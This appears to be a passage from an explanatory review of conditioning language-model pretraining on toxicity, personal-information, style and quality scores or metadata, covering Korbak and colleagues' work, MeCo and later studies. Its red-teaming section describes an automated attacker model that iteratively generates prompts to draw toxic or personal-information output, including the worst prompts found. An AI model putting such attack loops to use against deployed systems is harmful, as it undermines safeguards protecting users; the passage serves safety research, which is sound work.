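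The last two methods come from reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the usual training signal for each sentence by exp(R/β), where R is the sentence's score and β is a constant, so higher-scoring sentences have more influence on training. Advantage-weighted regression uses exp((R − V)/β) instead, where V is the model's running estimate of the score, so a sentence gets extra weight for scoring better than expected.

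The simpler version reduced the weight of undesirable sentences very mildly. For toxicity, R is minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, and β was 1, so the most toxic sentence still counted 37% as much as the least toxic one. For personal information, β was 10, so even a sentence with one item every 20 characters would have kept 99.5% of its weight, which is hardly different from standard training.

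### What happened to the scores

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model, giving the conditional model its good token and the others no prompt. They graded the samples with the same scorer that had labelled the training data, then averaged the grades to get each model's misalignment score.

Standard training ended with a toxicity score of 0.0141 and conditional training with 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. Most samples from either model were harmless, so the team also looked at the worst sample in 25 and found drops of a similar size. The score kept falling throughout training with no clear sign of levelling off, which suggests that more data would have lowered it further.

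Even so, the model fell short of its target. Every training sentence with the good token had a toxicity score of about 0.00056 or less, so a perfect learner would have averaged less than that, but the model averaged about twice as much. Part of the gap may come from how the team generated and graded text. Detoxify scored whole samples instead of sentences, and the team blocked both score tokens after the start of each sample, so later sentences had no good token directly in front of them.

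Conditional training also had the best score on personal information, but filtering beat it on Python style. Unlikelihood training did well on toxicity but improved the other two scores only slightly. Its much smaller α may explain the small gain on Python style, but not the one on personal information, where α was the same as for toxicity. The two weighted methods were barely better than standard training on any task, as expected with such mild weights.

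### What happened to ability

A model could get a perfect toxicity score by writing nothing but weather reports, so the team also checked what each method cost in general ability. Their main measure was the distance from GPT-3. They had GPT-3 write 4,096 short texts and computed

(1/N) · Σ log(p_GPT3(x) / p(x))

where N is the number of texts and p(x) is the probability that the small model gives to a text. This estimates the KL divergence between the two models, and a lower number means the small model predicts GPT-3's writing better. For Python they used Codex, a version of GPT-3 for code.

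On toxicity, conditional training had a better misalignment score than every other scorer-based method and stayed closer to the reference model. On personal information and Python, it was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method beat it on both measures at once. It was the only method on the frontier for all three tasks. Filtering was farther from the reference model than any other method on personal information and Python.

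Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is biased. GPT-3 learned to imitate the web, so a model that doesn't imitate part of the web scores worse even if it has lost no skill. They therefore also fine-tuned the finished models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of tests in which a model classifies text, for example by whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

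| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A GPT-2 with no pretraining scored 53.4, and OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 76.0. Repeated runs of the standard and conditional models varied by a little under one point, so the difference between 71.4 and 72.1 could easily be chance. Conditional training does not seem to have lowered the score here, and filtering lowered it very little.

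The poor toxicity results for the two weighted methods may be due more to the training settings than to the methods. Those runs used batches of 1,024, compared with 64 for standard training, so they made a sixteenth as many parameter updates over the same number of tokens. On personal information, both methods used batches of 64, and their results were close to those of standard training.

The conditional models were also slightly better than the standard ones on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Their samples were a bit less varied but not much more repetitive.

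Code was the exception, because the conditional model did worse than the standard model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests that check whether a solution works. Filtering and both weighted methods matched or beat conditional training, but only filtering caught up with standard training, and only when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. Filtering produced the tidiest Python and, among the methods that used a score, the Python most likely to work. It also moved furthest from Codex, so that distance was a poor guide to coding ability in this case.

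It isn't clear why tagging lost its advantage on code. A tag on a single line doesn't reflect the surrounding code, so it may be a worse signal than an average over a file. Programmers who write tidy files may also write better programs, and only the filter selects for that.

### Red-teaming

Samples without a prompt show what a model does when left alone. To see what it does under pressure, Korbak and colleagues set another language model to attack it, a practice known as red-teaming. The attacker was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Starting from a pool of prompts, it went through ten rounds of the following:

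1. Give each new prompt to the target model, collect 512 responses and average their misalignment scores.
2. Pick four prompts from the pool at random, with a strong preference for those that drew the worst responses.
3. Show these four to InstructGPT as examples, ask it for more like them, and add 20 new prompts to the pool.

The team ran the procedure ten times for each model and task. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model did better on average after ten rounds of attack than the standard model did after one. Filtering was also robust. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity, by a wide margin, but the least robust on personal information. The unlikelihood model trained to avoid toxicity also did very badly on LAMBADA, so it may have lost much of its ability in becoming less toxic.

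No method stopped the attacker. For every model trained with a scorer, the average score kept rising and had not clearly leveled off after ten rounds, and a determined person could presumably continue longer. The team concluded that these models were much more robust than standard ones but not safe in every situation.

The single worst prompt for each model gives a less flattering picture than the averages:

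| Task | Standard model | Conditional model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On two of the three tasks, the attacker found a prompt that drew worse responses from the conditional model than any of its prompts drew from the standard model.

For personal information, the prompt was a list of five made-up email addresses. A score of 0.058 means one item of personal information every 17 characters, which is about the length of an email address, so the model most likely continued the list. In training, a sentence full of email addresses always came after the bad token (apart from the untagged 1%). Here the good token came first, as in the bakery example where a user types the start of an insult, and the prompt had much more influence than the token. The standard model would probably have continued such a list too.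 Because the attacker searched separately against each model, the table compares different prompts, and which ones the attacker found depended partly on luck.

The Python figure is partly an artefact, because only for this task did the team score the prompt together with the response. The conditional model's worst prompt put ten assignments on one line, starting with "A=1;B=2;C=3;". It broke the rule about spaces around the equals sign ten times before the model had written anything, so a good part of the 0.71 must come from the prompt. The same applies to the standard model's worst prompt, which assigned 26 numbers to 26 letters with no space after the commas.

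### Early and late feedback

Developers usually pretrain a model on everything and correct it afterwards. To compare this with tagging from the start, Korbak and colleagues took models from the standard runs and switched them to training with score tokens partway through. One switched at the halfway point and trained with tags for the remaining 1.66 billion tokens. The other switched after 90% of the data and trained with tags for the remaining 330 million or so. All the models saw the same text in the same order.

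On personal information, the model trained with tags from the start reached a misalignment score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when tagging began halfway through training and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The team describes early tagging as two to three times as effective as tagging the last tenth, though these figures give a ratio of about 1.8. The gap was also clear on toxicity, and neither late model caught up on any of the three tasks. Red-teaming widened the gap. On personal information, the attacker needed ten rounds to get the early model to the score that a late model had after one.

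In a summary for AI safety researchers, the team offered the Fresh Start Hypothesis as an explanation: it is easier to learn desirable behaviour than to forget undesirable behaviour. On this view, a model that has read a billion tokens of unlabelled web text has already learned to insult people, and tags added later have to undo that. A model trained with tags from the start never learns to insult people without the bad token in front. The team acknowledged that they didn't have strong evidence for the hypothesis. They relied on the evidence that large models are slow to forget their training data, and said this might not carry over to training that actively pushes a model to forget.

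The results fit the hypothesis, but differences in the amount of tagged text could also explain them. The early model had tags on all 3.32 billion tokens, and the late ones on half or a tenth of that. If models get better at using score tokens as they train on more tagged text, these models would rank in the same order even if unlearning were no harder than learning. The team's curves show steady improvement with more tagged text, so the difference in amount must account for at least part of the gap.

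The late models were also handicapped, separately from their bad habits, because the good and bad tokens were new to them. Adding the two tokens to the vocabulary made the models noticeably worse in both behaviour and ability for about the first 100 million tokens. For the model that had only 330 million tokens left, that was nearly a third of its remaining training.

A better test would give two models the same amount of tagged text, one early in training and the other late. Korbak and colleagues plotted something close to this for toxicity in an appendix, where one model saw tags only in the first half of training and the other only in the second. They don't cite this comparison in support of the hypothesis, and it would be hard to interpret because the first model spends the second half of training on unlabelled web text, so it can learn more insults just before the test.

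The comparison also leaves out fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, the method that companies actually used. The team tried it but dropped those runs because the results weren't competitive with ordinary fine-tuning on labelled text. Reinforcement learning may work poorly on such small models, or it may have needed more tuning than it got. In his thesis, Korbak states more carefully that feedback given from the beginning usually works better than feedback saved for fine-tuning on labelled text. The team also concedes in its summary that building an assistant like ChatGPT would probably take more data with tagging than with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They hoped tagging could reduce the amount of human feedback a model needs later, but they didn't test this.

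In the one larger study of timing, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added rewritten versions of harmful pages and examples of refusals to the training text, and put a warning tag in harmful passages. They introduced these changes at the start of training, after 20% or after 60%, and trained one model on safe text throughout.

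The best time to start during pretraining depended on how the model generated text. When the search for a continuation used the warning tag, as in Maini and colleagues' method, starting at the beginning worked best. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest models straight after pretraining, and the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe. Sam and colleagues suggest that the tag needs all of training to become a reliable signal of harm, while a model may learn more from the rewritten pages and refusals once it already knows the language.

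The first result supports what Korbak's team concluded about tags, although again the early model had trained on the most tagged text. The second is evidence against a general rule that earlier is better. Neither is evidence about unlearning, because all the models trained only on safe text before the change and had little bad behavior to unlearn. The amount of altered text also varied with the starting time, as it did in 2023, but safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so timing itself probably matters somewhat.

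### What it costs to score a corpus

Tagging a corpus requires running the scorer over all of it. Training a model takes roughly three times as much compute as running a model of the same size over the same text. Detoxify is built on a network of 124 million parameters, the same size as the models trained on its scores, so by this rule of thumb it added about a third to the compute for each training run on the toxicity task. For a language model of 70 billion parameters, it would add about 0.06%. A rule-based scorer such as the PEP 8 checker needs almost no compute, whatever the size of the language model.

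Korbak and colleagues make the same point without giving numbers. They argue that a scorer can be much smaller than the language model being trained, and that developers can shrink it further by training a small network to copy it or by storing its parameters at low precision. They also note that Google reported good results on toxicity for PaLM 2 after adding control tokens to only a fraction of the data. Scoring takes a lot of compute if the scorer has to be a large model, which is why the FineWeb team trained a small model to copy Llama's grades.

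Changing the scores after pretraining is likely to cost more than the scoring itself. A developer who finds a fault in the scorer after fine-tuning a model can fix the scorer and fine-tune again, but if the scores went into pretraining, using new ones requires another pretraining run. Castillo and colleagues call this the problem of pre-committing, and they chose their vocabulary of 844 features partly to avoid it. They hope that many features will let a developer describe whatever turns out to matter later.

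### Does it hold for larger models?

The closest thing to an independent check was *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), which came out in the same month as the original. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on roughly 190 to 300 billion tokens. They scored chunks of 2,000 tokens with Perspective. In one version they put a label such as "toxicity: 0.1" in front of a chunk, and in the other they put an instruction in plain English, such as "This is a non-toxic post." About two thirds of the chunks got no instruction.

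The models then continued the 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues had collected. With the instruction in front of each opening, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell by 61% compared with standard training, to 0.14. Filtering cut it by 17%. Accuracy on five standard tests of language and common sense stayed about the same. Almost all of the benefit depended on including the instruction when the model generated text. Without it, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller.

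This comparison of tagging and filtering was uneven. The filter removed only chunks with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, about 4% of the data, and replaced them with cleaner ones. The non-toxic instruction went only to chunks below 0.1, so it marked much cleaner text than the filter let through. A filter set at 0.1 might have done about as well as tagging. The study is more convincing as evidence that tagging works on models ten times the size of Korbak's, with far more data, because the gains were consistent across all four combinations of model size and data. But it covers only toxicity, and does not examine red-teaming or early and late tags.

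*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, found little research on how the method scales with the size of the model, the complexity of the preferences or the amount of feedback. That still seems to be true. The thirteenfold drop in toxicity in the 2023 experiments came from models with 124 million parameters. No direct replication of those experiments at a larger scale has come to light from 2024 to 2026, though one may exist. Later projects built on the idea but changed several things at once. Maini and colleagues combined a warning tag with rewritten pages and refusals, so their results can't be attributed to the tag alone. Castillo and colleagues went up to 3 billion parameters and found that their model was more resistant to hostile prompts than similar open models. But they replaced the good and bad tokens with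 hundreds of features and a separate part of the network to read them, and they didn't repeat the three original tasks.

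## What do quality scores and source metadata add to pretraining?

Korbak and colleagues labelled training text to change what a model writes, while other researchers label it to help the model learn more from the same amount of text. Their method, metadata conditioning, places a document's source, topic, quality score or similar facts next to its text during pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with web pages about Apple's Tim Cook, some of which are biographies and others memes ("Tim doesn't cook anymore"). A label indicates which kind each page is.

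### MeCo

Gao and colleagues at Princeton called their method MeCo, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown. For the first 90% of training, they put the address of the source website, such as Wikipedia's or the Guardian's, in front of each document. For the last 10%, the cooldown, they trained the model on plain documents so that people could later use it without supplying an address. The learning rate and other settings carried on as before.

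MeCo's loss covers only the document, because predicting the web address slightly hurt the results in early trials. Collecting the addresses takes no extra work, since web crawls already record them.

In the main experiment, the team trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text, then gave them ten tests, mostly multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples in each prompt. The standard model averaged 55.7 and MeCo averaged 56.7. A standard model trained on 240 billion tokens also averaged 56.7, so MeCo matched its score with a third less data.

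At this stage of training, another 80 billion tokens raise a standard model's score by only one point, so a small gain in score amounts to a large saving in data. Two of the ten tests, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, accounted for 85% of MeCo's gain, and MeCo did worse than the standard model on three others. MeCo gained 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, but scores on that test fluctuate during training. The standard model had scored 50.2 after 48 billion tokens and had fallen back to 46.0 by the end. MeCo also did not get better at predicting unseen text. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the standard model.

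The team repeated the comparison at other sizes:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Standard | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

Each figure comes from a single run. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of the standard run on different data, and the average varied by about 0.1. Full repeats would probably vary more, because these runs shared the first nine tenths of their training. The gain at 600 million parameters could easily be chance. But MeCo did better at all four sizes, and by about a point on two other collections of web text, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

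### Training without the plain-text phase

The team also tried other ways of combining labelled and plain documents. None of the test prompts in this comparison contained an address.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses on all documents | 50.3 |
| Addresses on 90%, plain documents mixed in throughout | 56.4 |
| Addresses on the first 90%, then plain documents (MeCo) | 56.7 |

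A model that always saw a web address with its training text did much worse when prompted without one. Most of the drop was on CommonsenseQA, where its score fell from 64.8 to 37.2, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where it fell from 42.7 to 28.8.

The timing of the plain text seems to matter much less. Mixing it in throughout training scored 0.3 points lower than saving it for the end, a difference that may be noise. Extending the final phase to 20% of training made almost no difference, and at 30% the average fell to 56.2.

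### Choosing an address at inference

MeCo models are meant to work without a web address in the prompt, but a user can still supply one. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable website for each test, such as a fact-quiz site for OpenBookQA, and put its address before the questions. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the standard model's barely changed. No training document came from these sites, so the MeCo model must have relied on the words in their names.

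Real addresses had larger effects when the prompt contained no worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, MeCo scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The parameters were the same in all three cases, so the address changed how much of its knowledge the model used.

The team measured toxicity the same way Korbak and colleagues did. Putting Wikipedia's address in front of the prompt lowered toxicity for both the standard model and MeCo, but MeCo's fell further, to several times below the standard model's toxicity without an address. The final 10% of training, on plain text, evidently had not erased what MeCo had learned about addresses.

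Wikipedia contains little abuse, so its web address works as a rough "good" token even though no one scored the training text for toxicity. The address also steers the model toward Wikipedia's subjects and encyclopedic style. A developer who only wants a polite chatbot may not want those, and a toxicity score token targets toxicity more narrowly.

### Why addresses help

Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string of characters, using the same string for every page from a site, and got the same average of 56.7. So telling the model which documents belong together is enough to speed up learning. Readable names do matter for steering, because the model couldn't interpret a random string for an invented website.

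Groups based on content worked about as well. The team had a Llama model write a topic of two or three words for each document, such as "technology leader biography", and the average was 56.6. They don't recommend this as a practical method because writing the topics took about 1,500 hours of GPU time, as much as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Very broad groups, based only on the ending of the web address, such as "org", helped less, with an average of 56.2.

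The team has two tentative explanations. The model may learn which sources are useful and prioritise them. The team cites earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li on made-up biographies, in which a special token in front of the useful text helped a model memorise it. Alternatively, grouping text by source may help the model organise what it learns, even if it doesn't learn which groups are better. The result with random strings fits both explanations, because a model can learn that a source is useful even when the source's name is meaningless.

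### Classifier scores as metadata

If the first explanation is right, a quality score should help at least as much as an address, because it marks the useful pages directly. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) tested this by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passed a filter for educational value. Each page still had its score of 0 to 5 from the small classifier. As in MeCo, the models didn't have to predict the metadata, but the 10% of documents without metadata were spread throughout training.

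Training with quality scores brought no benefit. With five worked examples in each prompt, the standard model averaged 46.7 over nine tests and the model trained with scores averaged 46.6. Putting "Quality Score: 5", the label for the best text, in front of the questions raised the second model's average to 47.0. A model trained with topic and format labels, which have 576 possible combinations, averaged 46.7. Training with full web addresses raised the average to 47.8, and that model matched the standard one after only 60 billion tokens. Adding the quality score to the address lowered the average to 46.1, below that of the standard model.

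They also trained a model with MeCo's schedule, and it scored 46.7, the same as the standard model. They suggest that differences in data, model and test software may explain why they couldn't reproduce Gao's result. The main finding, that addresses help, did hold in their own version with plain documents mixed in.

Although the scale runs from 0 to 5, only the scores 3, 4 and 5 were left, because the FineWeb filter had already removed every page below 3. A score therefore carries far less information than a web address. Three values can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per document, and less if most pages share one value.

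Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) followed this up with a finer score in *Beyond URLs*. FineWeb-Edu rounds the classifier's decimal output to a whole number. The team instead kept one decimal place and dropped the point, so 3.7 became 37, which gave up to 26 values (25 to 50) rather than three. They also replaced the 576 topic and format classes with free-form labels from a Llama model, and tried each kind of metadata before and after the text. The table gives average scores on the nine tests, again with 100 billion training tokens.

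| Metadata | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three values | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, up to 26 values | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 classes | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five meaningless tokens | 47.1 | not tested |

A model trained with the fine-grained quality score in front of the text needed 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's final result, the same saving as with web addresses. Putting the coarse score in front didn't help.

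### Granularity

A coarse score may fail to help because its groups are too broad. A page of physics notes and a local history essay can both score 3, so the label does little to help the model predict the text that follows. A finer score narrows the range of likely text somewhat, and a URL narrows it much more. Gao's result with URL endings is consistent with this explanation.

The evidence for the score itself is weaker than the two studies suggest. Both report identical results on all nine tests for the standard model and for the model trained with the coarse score in front of the text, so these results appear to come from the same two training runs. *Beyond URLs* reports averages over three runs, but only for the configurations that beat standard training. The difference between the fine and coarse scores is 0.7 points, and two thirds of it comes from CommonsenseQA, where results fluctuate.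 An unlucky run with the coarse score could account for much of the difference.

The results with the five meaningless tokens are another reason for caution. The same five new vocabulary entries preceded 90% of the text, so they carried no information about any particular document. They still raised the average by 0.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the fine score. The team measured how strongly the model drew on each token when processing documents of different quality, and found a distinct pattern for each level of quality but not for each topic or format. They concluded that the model had learned to sort text by quality without labels. If so, quality labels may add only a little to what the model learns without them.

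Combining the fine-grained quality score with the address didn't improve the final result either. The model learned faster at first, but by the end it did about as well as one trained without metadata.

### Before or after the text

A label in front of a document can help the model predict every word of it. A label at the end comes too late for that, and instead gives the model one more thing to predict. For a text x and a label c, the two orders describe the same combined probability:

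p(c) · p(x | c) = p(x) · p(c | x)

When the label comes before the text and is left out of the loss, the model is trained only on p(x | c), the probability of the text given the label. When the Swiss team put the label at the end, they kept it in the loss, so the model was trained on both p(x) and p(c | x). Learning to predict quality from the text may lead the model to represent features that are also useful for other tasks. A developer can't steer such a model by putting a high score in the prompt, because the score always followed the text in training.

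Coarse scores worked better than fine ones when placed at the end of the text, whereas fine scores worked better at the front. *Beyond URLs* suggests that learning to predict the second digit came at the expense of other skills. The model did predict the fine scores very accurately, but the difference in the averages comes entirely from Social IQA, a test about everyday social situations, where the model with fine scores got 36.5 and the one with coarse scores got 40.6. On the other eight tests taken together, the model with fine scores was slightly ahead, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule about position.

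The team looked for further support by probing, which means training a small classifier to predict a property of the text from a model's internal activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. The team trained probes on the activations at the 100th token of each document to predict its topic, its quality score or, for a set of Guardian articles, its author.

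When metadata came before the text, the topic was easier to read from the model than from the standard model, whether the labels were fine or coarse, though fine labels had a small but steady advantage. When the score came at the end, the model trained on coarse scores did better on topic, especially in its early layers, and the one trained on fine scores did slightly better on quality. This fits the idea of neglected skills. The standard model did worst on all three properties.

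Probes can find information in a model, but they can't show that the model uses it. The quality probe's labels also came from the FineWeb classifier, so the probe measures only how well a model has learned that classifier's scores. The team says it still doesn't clearly understand why metadata works.

### Short prompts

Most users don't put a web address or a quality score before their question, so the model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text it is dealing with. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that training with metadata can make a model worse at this.

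The researchers used an artificial language so that they could know exactly what the metadata referred to. They generated each sentence with a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols with strings of other symbols. Each sentence took five rounds of replacement, and in each round the program picked one of two sets of rules, which gave 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The metadata recorded which sets it had picked. Some models saw no metadata in training, while others saw it for one, three or all five rounds, in half of their training sentences. The researchers then gave each model the start of a new sentence without metadata and checked whether the finished sentence was grammatical.

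| Rounds revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

When prompts were only five symbols long, the models that had seen the most metadata failed almost completely. They recovered with longer prompts, where the models that had seen metadata for one or three rounds did slightly better than the model that had seen none. Full metadata gave no clear advantage at any prompt length.

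Probing gave similar results. After five symbols, a probe could identify the grammar better than chance from the activations of the model trained without metadata, but not from those of the models trained with three or five rounds of metadata. Most of the gap had closed by 50 or 100 symbols.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction in two. Let x be the prompt, y its continuation and j one of the 32 grammars:

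p(y | x) = Σ p(j | x) · p(y | x, j)

The probability of continuing a prompt x with y is the sum of p(j | x) p(y | x, j) over all grammars j. The model therefore has to learn both to infer the grammar from the prompt, p(j | x), and to continue the prompt under a given grammar, p(y | x, j). Metadata reveals the grammar, so sentences labelled with it train only the second skill. This extra training helps when the prompt is long enough to make the grammar easy to infer.

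The failure on short prompts is real, but the explanation may be incomplete, because one of the paper's results doesn't fit it well. When the models predicted the next symbol without metadata, their losses were almost identical, even at the fifth position. A model that can't identify the grammar from a short prompt should usually predict the next symbol less well.

Real text shows a milder version of the same pattern. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with URLs beat the standard model by 1.1 points when the prompt contained five worked examples, but by only 0.2 with none. Without examples, the model trained with quality scores did worse than the standard one, scoring 45.8 against 46.7. Worked examples also show the model what form the answer should take, so prompt length may not be the only reason for the difference. Gao and colleagues used five examples in all their comparisons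 between MeCo and standard training, so their finding that MeCo needs a third less data may not hold for short questions.

Developers can avoid the problem by always supplying the label, as Korbak and colleagues did with the good token, so that the model doesn't have to infer it. In the grammar experiments, models that received the metadata at inference predicted the text much better than any model did without it.

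### Step 3.5 Flash

At least one large developer, the Chinese company StepFun, uses metadata in this way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a StepFun model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token. StepFun pretrained it on about 17.6 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as Gao and colleagues used. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion, the model was trained to predict the metadata as well as the text. After that, StepFun kept the metadata in front of the text but excluded it from the loss.

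This schedule falls between MeCo, which never trains the model to predict the metadata, and Korbak's models, which are always trained to predict it. Predicting the labels may help a model learn what they mean, then stop being useful once it has learned them. The model's strong results don't show whether the metadata helped, because they also depend on its design, data and lengthy fine-tuning.

### Introspective X Training

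Cui and colleagues at NVIDIA tag each document with a language model's assessment of it instead of its source. They use the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B to assess the documents, then train a model with either the resulting five-level label or a short critique placed before each document.

The largest experiments used models with 7.5 billion parameters and a mixture of general text, mathematics and code. In one, a model trained from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, with labels only on the maths and code, averaged 48.7 on eight tests, compared with 43.1 without labels. Others continued training a model on the same mixture after it had already been trained on 95 billion tokens. The table shows four of the eight tests, two on maths and two on programming, with the average over all eight.

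| Training and prompt | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 52.5 | 46.8 |
| Labels on all text | 68.5 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 56.4 | 53.2 |
| Labels on maths and code | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 60.0 | 53.1 |
| Critiques on maths and code | 59.5 | 46.5 | 54.9 | 60.9 | 55.7 |
| No feedback in training, critiques in the prompt | 29.7 | 48.7 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

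Labelling only the maths and code, which made up 15% of the text, worked as well on average as labelling everything. The team suspects that the judge grades ordinary web pages less reliably.

In runs on maths or code alone, standard training needed up to 2.8 times as much compute to reach the same scores. That figure includes the judge's compute. The judge processes each document only once, so its share of the total shrinks if the model trains on the same text several times.

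These gains are far larger than those from addresses or FineWeb scores, even though there are only five labels. One likely reason is that the prompt includes a label. When Cui and colleagues left it out, the model did about as well as one trained without labels. MeCo speeds up learning even if users never supply an address, whereas these labels work more like Korbak's good token, except that they improve maths and code rather than reduce abuse. The tests also differ. Quality can matter more when a model writes out a solution than when it picks an answer to a common-sense question, which is mostly what the Swiss team tested.

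Some of the improvement may come from better-presented answers. The model without feedback did worse on GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, than on MATH, which has competition problems. This suggests that many of its wrong answers on GSM8K weren't failures of arithmetic. The prompts contained no worked examples, so a label could help just by eliciting the kind of worked solution the test expects. The training mixture also contained GSM8K's own training problems, which the team thinks is why labelling all the text helped so much on that test.

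Prompting alone may also explain why critiques seem better than labels. A critique in the prompt describes the text to come, so it could help even a model that had never trained on one. To allow for this, Cui and colleagues tested the model trained without feedback using the same prefixes. Critiques raised its average from 46.8 to 49.6. That 2.8-point gain is slightly more than the 2.6 points by which critiques beat labels in the models trained with feedback. When the model trained without feedback had the same choice of prompts, training with labels improved on it by 6.3 points and training with critiques by 6.1.

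The team then tried labels on 12-billion-parameter models that had already been trained on much more data, either 12 or 18 trillion tokens. Further training on code raised the 12-trillion-token model's HumanEval score from 43.8 to 65.8 with labels and to 55.2 without. The results for the 18-trillion-token model were mixed. Training with labels put it about ten points ahead on HumanEval but nearly five points behind on MBPP. Further training on maths made the model worse at maths, though the decline was smaller with labels. Its GSM8K score fell from 92.1 to 87.5 with labels and to 78.3 without.

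Labels helped less in fine-tuning, adding 0.8 to 1.7 points to the average on three datasets. Developers choose fine-tuning examples carefully, so nearly all of them are good and get similar grades. For one dataset, the team had the judge compare documents in pairs, with seven comparisons for each document, and turned the results into a ranking. This added another 0.7 points.

The critiques did worst on code. In a run on code alone, they raised the HumanEval score from 35.7 to 45.9 but lowered the MBPP score from 49.6 to 47.5. Cui and colleagues blame the judge's instructions, which they wrote for text in general rather than for qualities of code such as correctness.

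## Does the model learn the intended property or the scorer's errors?

A judge with unsuitable instructions will give some good programs low grades, and every scorer makes mistakes. By the earlier argument from Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model would copy all these errors. A real model might do better if it learned the property that explains most of the scores but not the exceptions. To find out which happens, researchers need measurements that don't come from the scorer, and the best-known experiments include few of them.

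Korbak and colleagues used the same scorers to tag the training text, grade samples and guide the red-teaming attacks, so the thirteenfold drop in toxicity is a drop in Detoxify's estimate of toxicity. A model can lower that estimate by writing less abuse or by avoiding harmless sentences that Detoxify flags as toxic. How much this matters depends on how accurately each scorer measures the intended property.

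### The three scorers of 2023

Detoxify was trained on online comments, most of them short, so Korbak and colleagues split their training documents into sentences before scoring them. But a sentence from a novel or a court report still isn't a comment, so "likely to make someone leave a discussion" is an odd standard for judging whether it is toxic.

The threshold may have made this worse. A toxicity classifier returns a probability, so its score measures how certain it is that a text is toxic rather than how severe the insult is. Only about 5% of sentences got the good token, and most of the other 95% can't have been abusive. Those harmless sentences missed the cutoff mostly because Detoxify was less certain that they were harmless, which could depend on their topic or on a single unusual word. The good token may therefore have marked bland sentences as much as civil ones.

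The personal-information detector is further from its intended property, because it counts each name of a person, place or organisation the same as a credit card number. If it catches both names in the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.", it finds two items in 31 characters, a score of 0.065. That is worse than the 0.058 that the red-teaming attack got from the conditional model with a list of email addresses.

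A single detected item gave a sentence the bad token, so the good token marked sentences that named no people or places. A model that learned this rule perfectly could write about a scientist from a capital city but not name the scientist or the city. The rule would still allow "The man in the end house has HIV", which contains no name but could reveal his HIV status to all his neighbours. The misalignment score adds names and email addresses together, so it could fall a lot just because the model wrote fewer names.

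The Python style checker has the opposite problem. It makes few mistakes about style, but style is only a small part of what people want from code. On HumanEval, which is scored independently of the style checker, the conditional model did worse than the standard one even though its code was tidier. Tidiness probably wasn't the cause, since filtering did better on both style and HumanEval. But the result shows that a score can improve while the property it is meant to measure gets worse.

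### Human raters and Perspective

For toxicity, the best evidence on how far scores and human judgement diverge comes from two studies of 2021. Neither used score tokens.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a team at DeepMind started with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on web text and tried three ways to make it less toxic:

- They removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data and trained again. The strictest version dropped everything above 0.05 and kept 22% of the documents.
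- They generated up to four continuations for each prompt and returned the first that a separate classifier rated as very safe, or else the safest of the four.
- They used plug-and-play language models (PPLM), a method that adjusts a model's internal activations during generation to steer it away from toxicity.

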